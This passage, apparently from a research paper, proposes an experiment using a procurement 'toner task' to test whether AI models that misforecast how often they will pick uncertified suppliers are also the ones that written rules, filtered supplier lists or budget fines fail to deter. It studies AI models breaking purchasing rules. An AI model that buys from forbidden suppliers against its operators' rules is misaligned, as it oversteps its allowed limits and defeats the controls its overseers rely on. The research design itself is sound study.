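The toner task could provide such a test with a few changes. Researchers would first ask each model how often it expected to choose an uncertified supplier. They would then randomly assign it to the written rule alone, a supplier list that left out uncertified suppliers, or a fine that was actually deducted from its budget, with the size of the fine varying between runs. In some runs, only an uncertified supplier could deliver in time for a real emergency and the regulation would allow an exception, so a ban would block a legitimate purchase.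 Comparing the forecasts with the choices would show whether the models that misjudge themselves most are also the ones that penalties fail to deter.
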